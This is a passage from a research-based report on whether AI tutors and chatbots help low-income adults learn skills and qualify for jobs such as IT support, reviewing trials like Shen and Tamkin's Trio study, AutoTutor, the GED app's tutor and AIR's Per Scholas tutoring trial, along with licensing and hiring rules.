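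Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, studied the skill more directly by reading what students typed. They taught 318 university students Python or game theory in a single session and randomly gave 212 of them a GPT assistant. Everyone then took an exam without it. Students who had the assistant but never used it on the assignment scored about the same as those without one, and those who copied its answers did little better. Scores were higher among students who tried a problem first, questioned the assistant's answer or caught its mistakes.

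Students from higher-ranked universities and those who already knew more were more likely to work in these better ways. In the Python course, the gap between students from low-ranked universities and the rest was 32 percentage points. If the same holds outside universities, a free chatbot will most help people who have already learned how to study at school.

Study habits, however, accounted for only 14% to 19% of the link between background and exam scores in game theory, and about 31% in Python. Some of that may not be cause and effect, since a student who knows enough to catch the assistant's mistakes would probably have done well in the exam anyway. Contractor and Reyes cite a study that found a similar pattern among professionals, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided performance of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

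We don't know how easily people can learn to use AI well. Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in how to question a chatbot and check its answers, but their experiment didn't include such training. In the trials Contractor and Reyes reviewed, written guidance on using AI helped in one case but not in another.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults on a skill employers pay for. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A random half also had a GPT-4o-based AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz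 on Trio without AI.

Programmers with the AI assistant scored about 50%, compared with about 65% for those without it. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and if the assistant had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The researchers did this work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so any commercial bias would have favoured the opposite result.

People with the assistant took about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with the assistant finished both programs, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

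The biggest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with it. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they had to fix more errors themselves. This matters for the shop worker because IT support is largely a matter of finding out why something has stopped working. If she pastes every error message into a chatbot while setting up a home network, she will get it running sooner but have less practice for the job she wants.

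The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
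| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The better ways of using the assistant seem to have avoided the harm without adding much, and the two people who scored 86% are too few to prove otherwise. People chose how to work, so the abler ones may have chosen the better methods. Still, repeatedly asking the AI to fix the code was both the slowest approach and the one with the lowest scores, which is striking because it is such a natural thing to do when stuck.

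These programmers differed from the shop worker in ways that could make her results better or worse than theirs. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could, using a library they might never need again. She has more reason to learn the material and no need to rush, so she might use a chatbot more carefully than they did. At Middlebury College, access to an ordinary chatbot raised test scores among students who could win prizes for those scores.

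Other trials had results closer to Shen and Tamkin's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of them with 1,222 participants in total. AI improved people's work while they had it but lowered their later scores without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop was mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

Adults studying at home may struggle to test themselves without the chatbot, since nobody is there to warn them against using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around 25% still did after a sterner warning.

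### Adults with weak reading or maths

The learners described so far could all read technical English, which many adults find difficult. *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, reports that 28% of American adults were at the lowest levels of literacy in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. For numeracy the figure was 34%. People at literacy Level 1, one of those lowest levels, can find information on a page but can answer only simple, single-step questions, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

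A chatbot's usual reply runs to several paragraphs, which is too much for many of these readers. They can ask for shorter sentences, or talk to the chatbot and have it read its answers aloud, but they have to know these options exist. Typing is also slow for them. Adults in a writing course typed 22 words a minute, about half the usual speed, according to CREATE Adult Skills' *Adult Numeracy in the Digital Era*, a collection of updates from adult education research teams.

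Researchers have spent more than a decade building AutoTutor for Adult Reading Comprehension, an intelligent tutoring system for adults who read at the level of American pupils in grades 3 to 8. The learner has a three-way conversation with two computer characters, a teacher and a fellow student. A general chatbot gives learners an empty box to type in, but AutoTutor mostly has them click on answers. *Automated Disengagement Tracking Within an Intelligent Tutoring System* explains that this is because many of them find writing very hard.

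AutoTutor began as one part of a 100-hour reading course with teachers. IES's *Center for the Study of Adult Literacy* sorts the adults who used it into four groups:

| How they answered | How well AutoTutor suited them |
|---|---|
| Quickly and accurately | Probably too easy |
| Slowly and accurately | Probably about right |
| Quickly, with medium accuracy | They would have done better to slow down |
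| Slowly and inaccurately | Probably too hard |

So even a tutor designed for weak readers suited only one of the four groups. The University of Memphis, which helped to develop it, advises that slow and inaccurate readers need to practise recognising words first. Teachers on the course said that the training and coaching they received had been essential, so the software may work less well without a teacher.

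Whether AutoTutor works on its own is still unknown. IES's *Developing and Implementing a Technology-Based Reading Comprehension Instruction System* describes a project to turn it into a stand-alone tool, with extra lessons on skills such as using a mouse. Researchers planned to have at least 300 adults use it for 50 hours each and to compare each person's scores over time. Without a separate comparison group, the study could not show how much the adults would have improved without AutoTutor.

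Progress has been slow, partly because the original software dated from around 2012. CREATE Adult Skills' *Rebuilding AutoTutor for Today's Adult Learners* reports that the university team lacked the technical staff to modernise the software, and that many small literacy programmes had too few devices or no staff trained to use it. The team has since used generative AI to write new texts, questions and feedback, but has yet to run the larger trial.

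Weak readers may also find it hard to stay focused on a task on a screen. *It's about time!* found that adults at the lowest literacy levels spent much less time on each question in a digital test than better readers did, and suggests they may need support to stay engaged. Teachers can provide that support. CREATE Adult Skills reports early results from a teacher-led maths course for adults, with a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

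### The maths tutor in the GED app

Adults without a high school diploma can earn an equivalent credential by passing a set of exams called the GED. *Leveling Up with Innovation, Impact, and the Evolutionary Loop*, a set of slides for teachers from GED Testing Service, reports that 35% to 40% of learners work with an adult education programme, so most study alone. In July 2025 the company added an AI maths tutor called Syd to its phone app. Syd explains problems step by step in more than 250 languages. Free users get ten interactions a day and can pay for more, according to the California Department of Education's *GED & Me App Demo* (2026).

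This AI tutor comes about as close as any to reaching the people this report is about. The company's president, CT Turner, calls AI a "shame remover", and a 40-year-old may well prefer to ask software, rather than a stranger, how to add fractions. Fractions, decimals and percentages are among the topics learners ask about most.

GED Testing Service's *AI-Powered Mobile Learning Linked to Higher First-Time GED Pass Rates* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 learners had used the app's AI tutor by April 2026, in over 132,000 chat interactions. That is about seven each, which isn't much for someone stuck on fractions. But 46% of learners who answered a maths question in the app used the AI's help, while only 15% of Maryland students opened their optional tool. Having the tutor next to the practice question may encourage learners to use it, although pupils in Tennessee had the same arrangement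 and rarely wrote to their tutor.

The company also reports that app users' pass rates are three percentage points higher on first attempts, and up to five points higher among those who keep studying in the app and take another test. Neither figure shows that the tutor works, because the app wasn't randomly assigned and more motivated people are more likely to install it and keep using it. The three-point figure also includes app users who never opened the tutor.

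The company's slides separately claim that learners who use the tutor score five points higher in maths. That would matter, since the pass mark is 145 and the practice-test band just below it is only ten points wide. But the slides don't describe a comparison group. The Texas Education Agency nonetheless repeats the figure, telling learners that students who use the AI tutor score nearly five points higher on average, which many readers will take as a promise.

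Such comparisons can be misleading. In the same slides, learners who take the official practice test have a 60% likelihood of going on to sit a real exam, compared with 13% for those who don't. Much of this gap probably exists because people take a practice test when they already plan to sit the exam, though the slides describe it as the practice test's influence.

GED Testing Service has both the app's records and the exam results, so it could find out fairly cheaply whether the tutor works. It could switch the tutor on for a random half of new users and compare the two halves' pass rates. Even a good result would apply only to people who open the app, and nearly 60% of people who create an account make no measurable progress towards a test within a year.

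### When studying alone is most likely to work

Unsupervised study is most likely to succeed when someone else has already planned it. For example, an exam with a published syllabus defines what to learn and when to stop. The roadmap experiment provides weak evidence that beginners need this kind of planning more than they need extra hours. Self-study alone can't qualify someone for a job that requires a supervised course.

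How best to use a chatbot also depends on the subject. A+ covers both facts and hands-on skills, so the shop worker could ask for as many explanations of networking terms as she likes, but she should try to fix a broken connection herself before asking for help. If she gets stuck, she should ask why it failed and then make the repair herself. To find out whether she is ready, she needs to take an official practice exam with her phone in another room.

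She also has to read well enough to follow the explanations and know enough to question them. People who can't yet do that would probably do better starting with a teacher. In Texas, adult education programmes offer GED candidates classes and one-to-one maths tutors, and some learners get free exam vouchers.

The hardest thing to judge is whether a learner can keep studying. The Texas A&M students studied for only three days, with money at the end, and 29 still dropped out. None of the experiments in this section followed anyone who studied alone after work for months. Booking the exam early or finding a colleague to study with might help, but these studies report no results on either.

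## AI tutoring inside job training programmes

The shop worker could apply for a free course that leads to the CompTIA A+ exam instead of studying for it alone. Sectoral training programmes teach low-income adults the skills for jobs in one industry, usually within a few months, and then help them find work. Employers in that industry advise on what to teach. Per Scholas, one of these programmes, has among the best records of raising pay of any job training in the US. The research organisation AIR has tested an AI tutor in Per Scholas's IT course.

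### Who gets into Per Scholas

Per Scholas, a job training provider that began in the Bronx, New York, charges learners nothing for lessons or exams. *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs* (Cade, Amin and colleagues, 2023) describes its 12-week IT Support course, which had about 1,350 learners in 2021. Roughly half of Per Scholas learners had no qualification above a high school diploma, and about a third worked while they studied. The people AIR interviewed included a night-shift worker in financial trouble, a parent who had spent his adult life in the food industry and a labourer whose body needed a rest.

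Admission to Per Scholas is selective. The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government review of employment programmes, reports that applicants needed a high school diploma or GED and had to test at 10th-grade level in English and maths, the level expected at age 15 or 16, so adults with the lowest literacy would not get in. Staff then looked for people who seemed likely to finish the course and do well in IT, but who couldn't easily have found an IT job without it. Many applicants also drop out before the course begins, according to MDRC's *How Per Scholas Uses Research-Practice Partnerships to Drive Innovative Program Improvement*. MDRC, a research organisation that runs trials of social programmes, has been helping Per Scholas look for ways to admit more people without weakening its results.

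When researchers tested the Per Scholas programme, training took 15 weeks, full time. Learners studied how to repair computers and printers and troubleshoot networks, practised interview questions and prepared a 60-second pitch about themselves. Staff then used their contacts with local employers to help learners find jobs. The programme costs about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025).

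### Ten years of earnings

Two randomised trials with a total of 1,143 applicants tested whether Per Scholas training raises pay. In both, applicants who lost the lottery for a place could take other training, so the results show the effect of Per Scholas compared with the alternatives in New York.

The first trial had 443 applicants, who had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before. In the second year after the lottery, people offered a place earned an average of $19,343, 32% more than the $14,680 earned by those not offered one. Because people earned less while they were training, the gap over the two years together was only 15%, which could be due to chance. The earnings figures came from surveys, so they depend on what people remembered and chose to report.

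The second trial is stronger. It followed 700 people who applied between 2011 and 2013, using government pay records that covered 99% of them.

| Year after the lottery | Offered a place | Not offered a place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | 14% |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | 15% |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | 6% |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | 5% |
| All ten years | $304,500 | $262,500 | 16% |

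The $42,000 gain over ten years is about five times what the programme cost. The differences in years 9 and 10 are small enough to be due to chance, and it isn't clear whether the benefit was fading. Pay varies more between people as the years pass, which makes a steady effect harder to detect. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for the long-term follow-up and calls the overall evidence tentative, because both trials took place at the same site in the Bronx.

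Other sectoral programmes don't reliably do as well. The second trial was part of WorkAdvance, a larger trial that also tested providers in Brooklyn, Oklahoma and Ohio. CLEAR's *Employment and earnings effects of the WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, a review for the US Labor Department, reports no statistically detectable effect on earnings in year seven at any of those three providers. A trial in Washington, D.C. and Columbus, Ohio should make it clearer whether Per Scholas can repeat its results elsewhere. Arnold Ventures' *RCT evaluation of the Per Scholas workforce training program* lists that trial as running until 2027.

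Self-study has to be judged against this record. It costs much less, so it doesn't need to raise pay by as much, but nobody has yet shown that it raises pay at all.

### Better jobs more than extra jobs

Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, used the WorkAdvance data to find out where the extra pay came from. Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant certification from 8% to 54%. About two years after the lottery, people offered a place were 42 percentage points more likely to have their current or most recent job in IT. Their occupations also paid about $12,600 a year more on average.

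Per Scholas had a much smaller effect on whether people found work at all. In year 3, 81% of those offered a place were employed, compared with 75% of the comparison group, and from year 5 the gap was close to zero. Most people in the comparison group also found work, but it paid less.

The gain could come from the training, the help with finding a job, or both. Screening alone can't explain it, because the comparison group had passed the same screening. The experience of the Oklahoma and Ohio providers is some evidence that training matters. They at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them, but found the results disappointing and switched to training first. Later participants did somewhat better, though that could be chance.

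Someone studying alone gets no help finding a job, and none of these trials tested training without that help. Katz and colleagues think the help matters because many employers with well-paid jobs don't normally consider people from these backgrounds, and a programme the employer trusts can vouch for them. If so, the shop worker could learn everything on the course alone and still miss part of the programme's benefit.

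### A tutor for the hardest exam questions

AIR built its tutor with Per Scholas and the University of Memphis, which also helped develop AutoTutor. It was meant to help more learners pass the two A+ exams without taking more of the instructors' time. Each exam has five or six questions that describe a workplace problem and draw on several lessons, and instructors said these were among the biggest obstacles to passing. Learners had few practice questions that explained why an answer was wrong. One learner studying from home said "the real-world application is really existing only in my brain."

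In an invented example, an office computer can't reach the printer and the learner has to tick the likely causes. As in AutoTutor, the screen shows a tutor character and a student character. If the learner ticks a wrong cause, the student character makes the same mistake and the tutor corrects that character. The designers hoped this would make being wrong less unpleasant. The tutor then gives a hint and the learner tries again. After a second wrong answer, the system shows the right one, and the learner can click each option to read why it is right or wrong. A scenario has about ten of these smaller questions and takes 15 to 20 minutes.

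Three Per Scholas instructors wrote the prototype's hints, feedback and explanations, and a synthetic voice read them out. The prototype did not use a language model to talk to learners. AIR later said the system also uses AI to track what learners have mastered and choose material for them, but it has not described any part as a language model. The tutor is therefore an older kind of intelligent tutoring system, and its results are weak evidence about the effect ChatGPT would have in the same course.

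Scripted help is less likely to be wrong than help from a general chatbot, but learners could ask only the questions that instructors had anticipated, and some testers wanted fuller explanations than the script gave.

Writing the script took less time than expected. The instructors spent a total of about 40 hours on three scenarios, not counting training, and AIR planned about 12 more scenarios. Cade and colleagues estimated the cost at about $0.90 per scenario for each user, so 15 scenarios would cost about $14 per learner, a small addition to the $8,000 course.

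### The trial with 2,543 learners

AIR then ran a randomised trial with 134 course groups and 2,543 learners. *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* reports that learners with access to the tutor were 25% more likely to get their CompTIA certification within a month of the course ending. They were no more likely to finish the course or to earn further certifications.

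This evidence is unusually relevant because the learners were adults training for a particular skilled job and the outcome was a credential that employers recognise. Both groups had the same kind of course, with instructors and free exams, so the difference in their results comes from the tutor. It doesn't show whether the tutor would help someone who isn't taking a course.

Unsurprisingly, the tutor had no effect on completion. People leave job training because they run out of money, find work or have to look after someone, and practice questions don't help with any of those. The lack of further certifications suggests that the tutor helped people prepare for one exam but didn't change how they studied more generally.

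Learners used the tutor very little. Samia Amin of AIR and Tamara Johnson of Per Scholas write in Workshift that nearly half of those with access never opened it. Those who did used it about six times for 22 minutes each, a little over two hours in total. In the earlier interviews, 10 of the 12 people who tried the prototype had said they would study with it, and 10 had said that videos, such as Professor Messer's free A+ lessons, already helped them. Amin and Johnson say learners didn't object to the tutor but preferred tools they already knew.

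A 25% improvement is large for so little use. If the average includes everyone offered the tutor and only about half used it, the improvement among users must have been about twice as large. That is possible because the tutor covered the questions learners found hardest, and someone just below the pass mark needs only a few more points. But AIR's summary doesn't give the range of plausible effects, so we can't tell how much smaller the true figure might be.

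It also doesn't give the two certification rates, and "25% more likely" could mean a rise from 8% to 10% or from 60% to 75%. Per Scholas's usual certification rate is 80%, according to AIR's *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring*. That can't be the starting point, because a 25% increase would take it to 100%. The rate one month after the course must have been well below 80%, perhaps because many people take the exam later or because the 80% leaves out those who never finished. If many do pass later, some of the people the tutor helped may have passed anyway, only later. Passing sooner is still useful to someone without a wage, but it matters less than increasing the number who ever pass.

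AIR has been slower to report the learners' employment results. *Insights for Policymakers Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (AIR, 2024) gave autumn 2025 as the date for final results. The later summary gave May 2026 for employment and earnings results, but none appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### What the extra certifications could mean for jobs

Until those results appear, a rough calculation can show how large an effect to expect. AIR reports that Per Scholas graduates with an exam-based certification are about 72% more likely to get a job within four months than learners without one. The other starting figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the tutor raises the number of learners who get certified from 40 to 50 in every 100, or by 25%, and that 40% of people without a certification find a job within four months. About 69% of people with one would then find a job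 in that time (40% × 1.72).

| Out of 100 learners | Without the tutor | With the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 50 |
| Certified and in a job (69%) | 27.6 | 34.5 |
| Not certified but in a job (40%) | 24 | 20 |
| Total in a job | 51.6 | 54.5 |

On these figures, the tutor adds ten certifications but only about three jobs. Six or seven of the ten extra certified people get a job, but four would have found one anyway. Three is the most jobs the tutor could add through certification, because the calculation assumes that certification causes the whole difference in employment between certified and uncertified people.

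Changing the invented job rate doesn't raise the result much. If 58% of uncertified people found jobs, almost all certified people would, and ten more certifications would still add only about four jobs. The tutor could add more jobs only if it produced more than ten extra certifications, or if it also made people better in interviews or at the work.

Researchers would need about 4,600 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 51.6% to 54.5%, and AIR had 2,543 in total. If AIR eventually reports no significant effect on employment, that will be only weak evidence against a small gain from the tutor.

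### Why the 72% figure is probably too high

People who pass the exam differ from those who don't in ways that also help them get hired. They are likely to be better at IT, more organised and more confident, and less likely to be dealing with a sick child or an eviction. Some of the 72% gap would therefore exist even without the certificate. AIR's comparison may also be uneven, because it is between certified *graduates* and *learners* without a certification. If the second group includes people who dropped out, they missed the end of the course and perhaps the help with finding a job.

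Selection could also make certification look less useful than it is, because someone who gets a good offer in the last week of the course may not bother to take the exam. This probably affects fewer people, since most learners joined the course to get certified.

The second earnings trial provides a check on the example's 29-point figure. Per Scholas raised the share of people with a certification by 46 points. If each certification had raised the chance of having a job by 29 points, employment would have risen by about 13 points. It was up by 6 points in year 3, even though participants had also received training and help finding work. The check is only rough because a certification might help people find a job sooner without changing who has one three years later, and because AIR doesn't say whether its 72% refers to any job or only to jobs in technology.

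If AIR's trial counts any job as employment, its employment results may miss the main benefit, since most of the extra pay in earlier trials went to people who would have worked anyway but got better jobs. A shop worker who moves to an IT help desk counts as employed both before and after. The trial's earnings results will therefore matter more than its employment results.

### AI in the timetable

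Amin and Johnson say that Per Scholas and AIR now plan how to get learners to use a tool before they launch it. The current IT support course goes much further. Per Scholas' *Systems Support* describes 20 hours a week on an AI platform, with lessons that adjust to each learner's pace, virtual labs and feedback from an AI tutor called Azari. Making AI part of the course should solve the problem of people never opening it. But the earnings record comes from courses that ran for years before this platform existed, so it may not carry over. The course could become less effective if the platform replaces time with instructors, though learners may lose little if it replaces time they would have spent studying alone.

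Per Scholas has also tested Coach, an AI career coach from the nonprofit CareerVillage that helps people prepare for job applications. In two pilots with more than 300 learners, Per Scholas compared letting learners use Coach as they liked with building it into weekly career sessions from the start of the course.

With Coach built in, 92% of learners used it, and 89% of cybersecurity learners got their certification. That usage rate is much higher than the take-up of AIR's tutor, but the two aren't directly comparable, since almost anyone who attends a class will use a tool the class is built around. The certification figure is harder to credit to Coach, which doesn't teach cybersecurity. Per Scholas doesn't describe assigning learners at random, and its announcement gives no matching figures for the flexible version, so the 89% may reflect the course or the people who took it.

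Learners said they felt more comfortable asking the AI some career questions than asking a person, and staff spent less time preparing sessions. Per Scholas acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how Coach affects long-term employment. Bellwether's *Built for Learning* (2026) reports that young adults at another training nonprofit, Generation, felt more optimistic about their job search after using Coach in an earlier pilot in 2023, but greater optimism doesn't necessarily lead to more interviews.

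AIR's current study of AI job-search tools at Per Scholas is meant to measure job outcomes directly. It is comparing five combinations of the tools, with different amounts of encouragement from staff. In a second stage, Per Scholas will use the most promising combination across its courses. AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that this stage will track how many people get jobs and how long it takes them.

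AIR describes the second stage as a study of how people use the tools and of trends in jobs and pay, and doesn't mention a comparison group without the tools. This is a weakness because if graduates find work faster in 2027 than in 2025, the cause could be the tools, a better job market or a change in who enrolled. The first stage could give clearer answers if AIR assigns the five combinations at random, but for job outcomes it would have the same sample-size problem as the tutoring trial.

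### Online tutoring and apprenticeships in Germany

Evidence that tutoring by itself affects what people do after leaving education is rare. The best example is a study of human tutors who taught low-performing German secondary pupils one-to-one online. In *Online Tutoring, School Performance, and School-to-Work Transitions*, Anger, Christoph and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which of 839 pupils to offer tutoring, then tracked what they all did next.

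Six months after the programme began, the estimated gain in maths grades from the tutoring was only 0.06 SD, which could easily be chance. A year later, pupils in the non-academic school tracks who had been offered tutoring were 5 percentage points more likely to have started vocational training. In Germany this usually means a paid apprenticeship leading to a recognised qualification, which is much closer to a skilled job than a better maths grade is.

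Pupils who had never had other tutoring gained more. Their maths grades rose by 0.14 SD, and those in non-academic tracks were 12 percentage points more likely to start vocational training. This fits the pattern in Sierra Leone and at Maryland, where the result seemed to depend on what the new help replaced. But the 12-point figure comes from a subgroup of a subgroup, and the full sample was only 839 pupils, so the true effect could be much smaller.

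It is odd that a programme with so little effect on grades changed what pupils did 18 months later. Better maths may have helped some of them win a place, since employers can look at grades. The tutors may also have helped in ways that a maths grade doesn't measure, such as by making pupils more confident or asking whether they had applied for anything. An AI tutor could probably provide the maths practice, but it is much less certain that a 16-year-old would apply because software had asked about it.

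## Which skilled jobs are open to the self-taught

To get a skilled job, someone who learns at home must be allowed to sit the qualifying exam or have a realistic chance of being hired without one, and the rules differ widely between occupations. Nurses and electricians need a licence, and applicants must first complete an approved course or years of supervised work, so private study alone can't qualify anyone. In IT support, anyone can pay to sit the exam for a certification that employers recognise. In much of software, sales and office work, the law requires no credential, and each employer decides whether to ask for one.

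| Job | Credential | Who can take the exam | Exam fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | Licence | Graduates of an approved nursing programme | $200, rising to $350 in February 2027 |
| Electrician | Licence in most places | People with years of supervised work | Varies by state |
| IT support technician | CompTIA A+, optional | Anyone | $530 for two exams |
| Cybersecurity technician | CompTIA Security+, optional | Anyone | $425 |
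| Bookkeeping clerk | None required | No exam | None |
| Software developer | None required | No exam | None |

### Jobs that require a licence

Registered nursing is one of the best-paid jobs that people can enter without a bachelor's degree, but every route into it requires attending a school. Median pay was $93,600 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. In a 2025 survey, the Bureau found that the minimum education required was a two-year associate's degree for 61.7% of nurses and a bachelor's for 38.2%.

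Texas requires applicants for a nursing licence to have completed an approved programme (Texas Occupations Code, section 301.252). In practice, this rule also keeps self-taught candidates out of the national exam, the NCLEX. According to *The Eight Steps of the NCLEX* (2026), from the council of state nursing boards (NCSBN), a candidate applies to a board and pays the exam fee, and can book a test only after the board declares her eligible. The fee is not refundable, so a self-taught candidate would lose it without taking the exam. It is $200 until the end of January 2027, according to AONL's *NCLEX fee to increase Feb. 1, 2027* (2026), and will then rise to $350, its first change since 2000, according to NCSBN's *NCLEX Fee Changes Feb. 1* (2026).

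Texas requires electricians to work 8,000 hours under a master electrician, about four years full-time, before it grants them a journeyman's licence. Some states leave the rules to cities. The hours are paid, so the hard part is finding an employer willing to take on a beginner. An AI tutor can't provide this work experience, but it can help with the algebra and the electrical code.

Some states let people take the insurance sales exam without a course, so a learner should check her state's rules before ruling out an occupation.

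### Jobs with an open exam

CompTIA, the industry body behind the A+ certification, sets no age or educational requirements for its exams, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. CompTIA's *A+ Core 1 & 2* recommends 12 months of experience in IT support, but beginners can take the exams without it. Candidates take two 90-minute exams, each with up to 90 questions, some of which involve carrying out a task on screen. Holders must renew the certification every three years.

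A voucher for one exam costs $265 in the US, according to Union Test Prep's *CompTIA A+ Exam*, so the pair costs $530. At the federal minimum wage, that is 73 hours' pay before tax. Free videos and chatbots have made the studying almost free, which leaves the exam as the main expense. Failing makes it worse, because each retake needs a new voucher, as CompTIA's *How Much Does the A+ Certification Cost?* warns. If a learner has a 70% chance of passing each time and keeps trying until she succeeds, the average cost is

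2 × $265 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $757

An official practice test that tells her to wait another month could easily pay for itself.

Security+, CompTIA's entry-level certification in cybersecurity, also has no formal requirements. Coursera's *What Is the CompTIA Security+ Certification?* gives the price as $425 in March 2026 and reports that CompTIA recommends two years of experience in IT administration. Other certifications are less open. The Project Management Professional, for example, requires years of experience leading projects, and more for people without a degree.

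### Jobs where the employer decides

Bookkeeping clerks, software developers and most sales staff need no licence, so anyone can apply. But employers can reject anyone without a degree, so self-taught applicants' chances depend on how many employers still do.

Many large American employers have announced in recent years that they would stop asking for degrees, but the announcements changed little at first. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and Harvard Business School. The study found that fewer than 4% of the postings that dropped a degree requirement led to hiring someone without a degree.

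*Credential Fluency*, a report by the same institute and OneTen, a coalition that promotes hiring by skill, has newer figures from more than 1,000 large employers. The researchers identified jobs at particular firms that no longer required a degree, then used online career profiles to see who was hired afterwards. The share of new hires with a non-degree credential, such as a certification, rose by 2 percentage points. Even this small rise may overstate the growth in hiring people without degrees, because many people with a certification also have a degree. The profiles cover about 40% of the US workforce, and people who have one are probably not typical of lower-income job seekers.

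Employers differ widely in how they treat the same credential. After adjusting for occupation and industry, the 10% of firms most open to non-degree credentials hired people with them 11 percentage points more often than the 10% least open. Whether a firm asked for a credential in its adverts did not predict whether it hired people who had one. Rao and colleagues name Visa and the American Red Cross among the firms that often ask for credentials but seldom hire people who have them, while Navy Federal Credit Union seldom asks for them but often hires people who have them.

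Credentials seem to help people without degrees most in computing. Holding one was associated with being about 23% more likely to be hired as an information security engineer, and about 13% more likely to be hired in computer user support, the job the shop worker wants. These associations may partly reflect the kind of person who gets certified.

Job adverts provide more recent evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 19.3% of US postings required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6% two years earlier. But the mix of jobs also changed. With the mix held constant and the figures averaged over 12 months, the share rose only from 18.5% in March 2024 to 18.6% in November 2025. The researchers interpret this as employers becoming slightly stricter. A rise of 0.1 percentage points is too small to show that, but it suggests that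 the long decline in degree requirements has stopped.

About half of postings (51%) list no education requirement, close to the 52% that Indeed Hiring Lab found in January 2024. Some of these jobs are still closed to people without degrees. Employers sometimes leave out a requirement that everyone in the field knows, such as a surgeon's medical degree, and Indeed cites research showing that jobs with no stated requirement typically go to graduates anyway.

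Degree requirements also vary by location. In Washington, D.C., 43.7% of postings required a bachelor's degree, compared with 11.3% in Mississippi. Most of that gap comes from the kinds of jobs on offer, so moving to Mississippi would not remove the degree requirement from a given job. Even for the same job titles, though, the adjusted share ranges from 10.6% in Alaska to 22.4% in Washington, D.C.

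Actual hiring has also favoured graduates lately. The Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index reaches a new record high* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for people with bachelor's degrees rose by 4.1% over the year, while the rate for people with a high school diploma or some college rose by 0.1%. Jobs that don't require a degree may still require experience. Indeed Hiring Lab counted 69.3% of software development postings in early 2026 as senior-level, which leaves little room for self-taught beginners even where employers don't require a degree.

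### Turning self-study into formal credit

Several routes let people earn a recognized credential for what they have learned on their own. They differ mainly in how much of the work a learner can do before enrolling anywhere.

The GED, the high school equivalency exam, requires no course. Its four subject tests together cost under $200 in most states and nothing in some. The GED alone rarely leads to a skilled job, but nursing schools, most electrical apprenticeships and Per Scholas require a diploma or equivalent, and federal student grants generally do too. For adults who left school early, it probably creates more opportunities than any other exam they can prepare for alone. High scores can also earn a few college credits.

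Learners can also earn college credit by examination. In the best-known scheme, the College Board's CLEP, a student takes a test in a subject such as introductory psychology or college algebra instead of attending the course. Each test costs about $100 and usually replaces a three-credit course, which would cost roughly $400 at a community college. CLEP suits study with a chatbot, since the syllabus is public and most of the questions are multiple choice. But each college decides which tests it accepts, and most require students to earn a minimum share of their credits in courses taken there. A learner who passes eight CLEP tests before choosing a college may find that only four count.

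In a competency-based degree, students move on as soon as they pass an assessment. Western Governors University, the largest American provider, charges a flat fee for each six-month term. At $4,000 a term, a degree costs $16,000 if finished in two years and $32,000 if finished in four. This is the only route where learning faster with an AI tutor would directly lower the cost. Students still pay for the time if they get stuck or lose a month caring for a sick child.

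California, Vermont, Virginia and Washington let people become lawyers without attending law school, by studying under a lawyer or judge and then passing the bar exam. California requires 18 hours of study a week, 48 weeks a year, for four years, or 3,456 hours in total. Candidates there need two years of college, or equivalent exam passes, before starting, and must pass another exam after the first year. This route saves a lot of tuition, but it is hard to find a lawyer willing to supervise someone for four years, and people from poor households are the least likely to know one.

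Apprenticeships combine a job with a course and pay wages from the start. A registered apprenticeship in the US includes at least 2,000 hours of work in total, and usually about 144 hours of classes a year. Electricians normally get their supervised hours this way. An AI tutor is most useful for getting in, because many electrical apprenticeships test applicants on algebra and reading. Someone who last did algebra 15 years ago could prepare for that test at home, but if she doesn't get a place, knowing algebra won't qualify her to work as an electrician.

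### The A+ with and without a course

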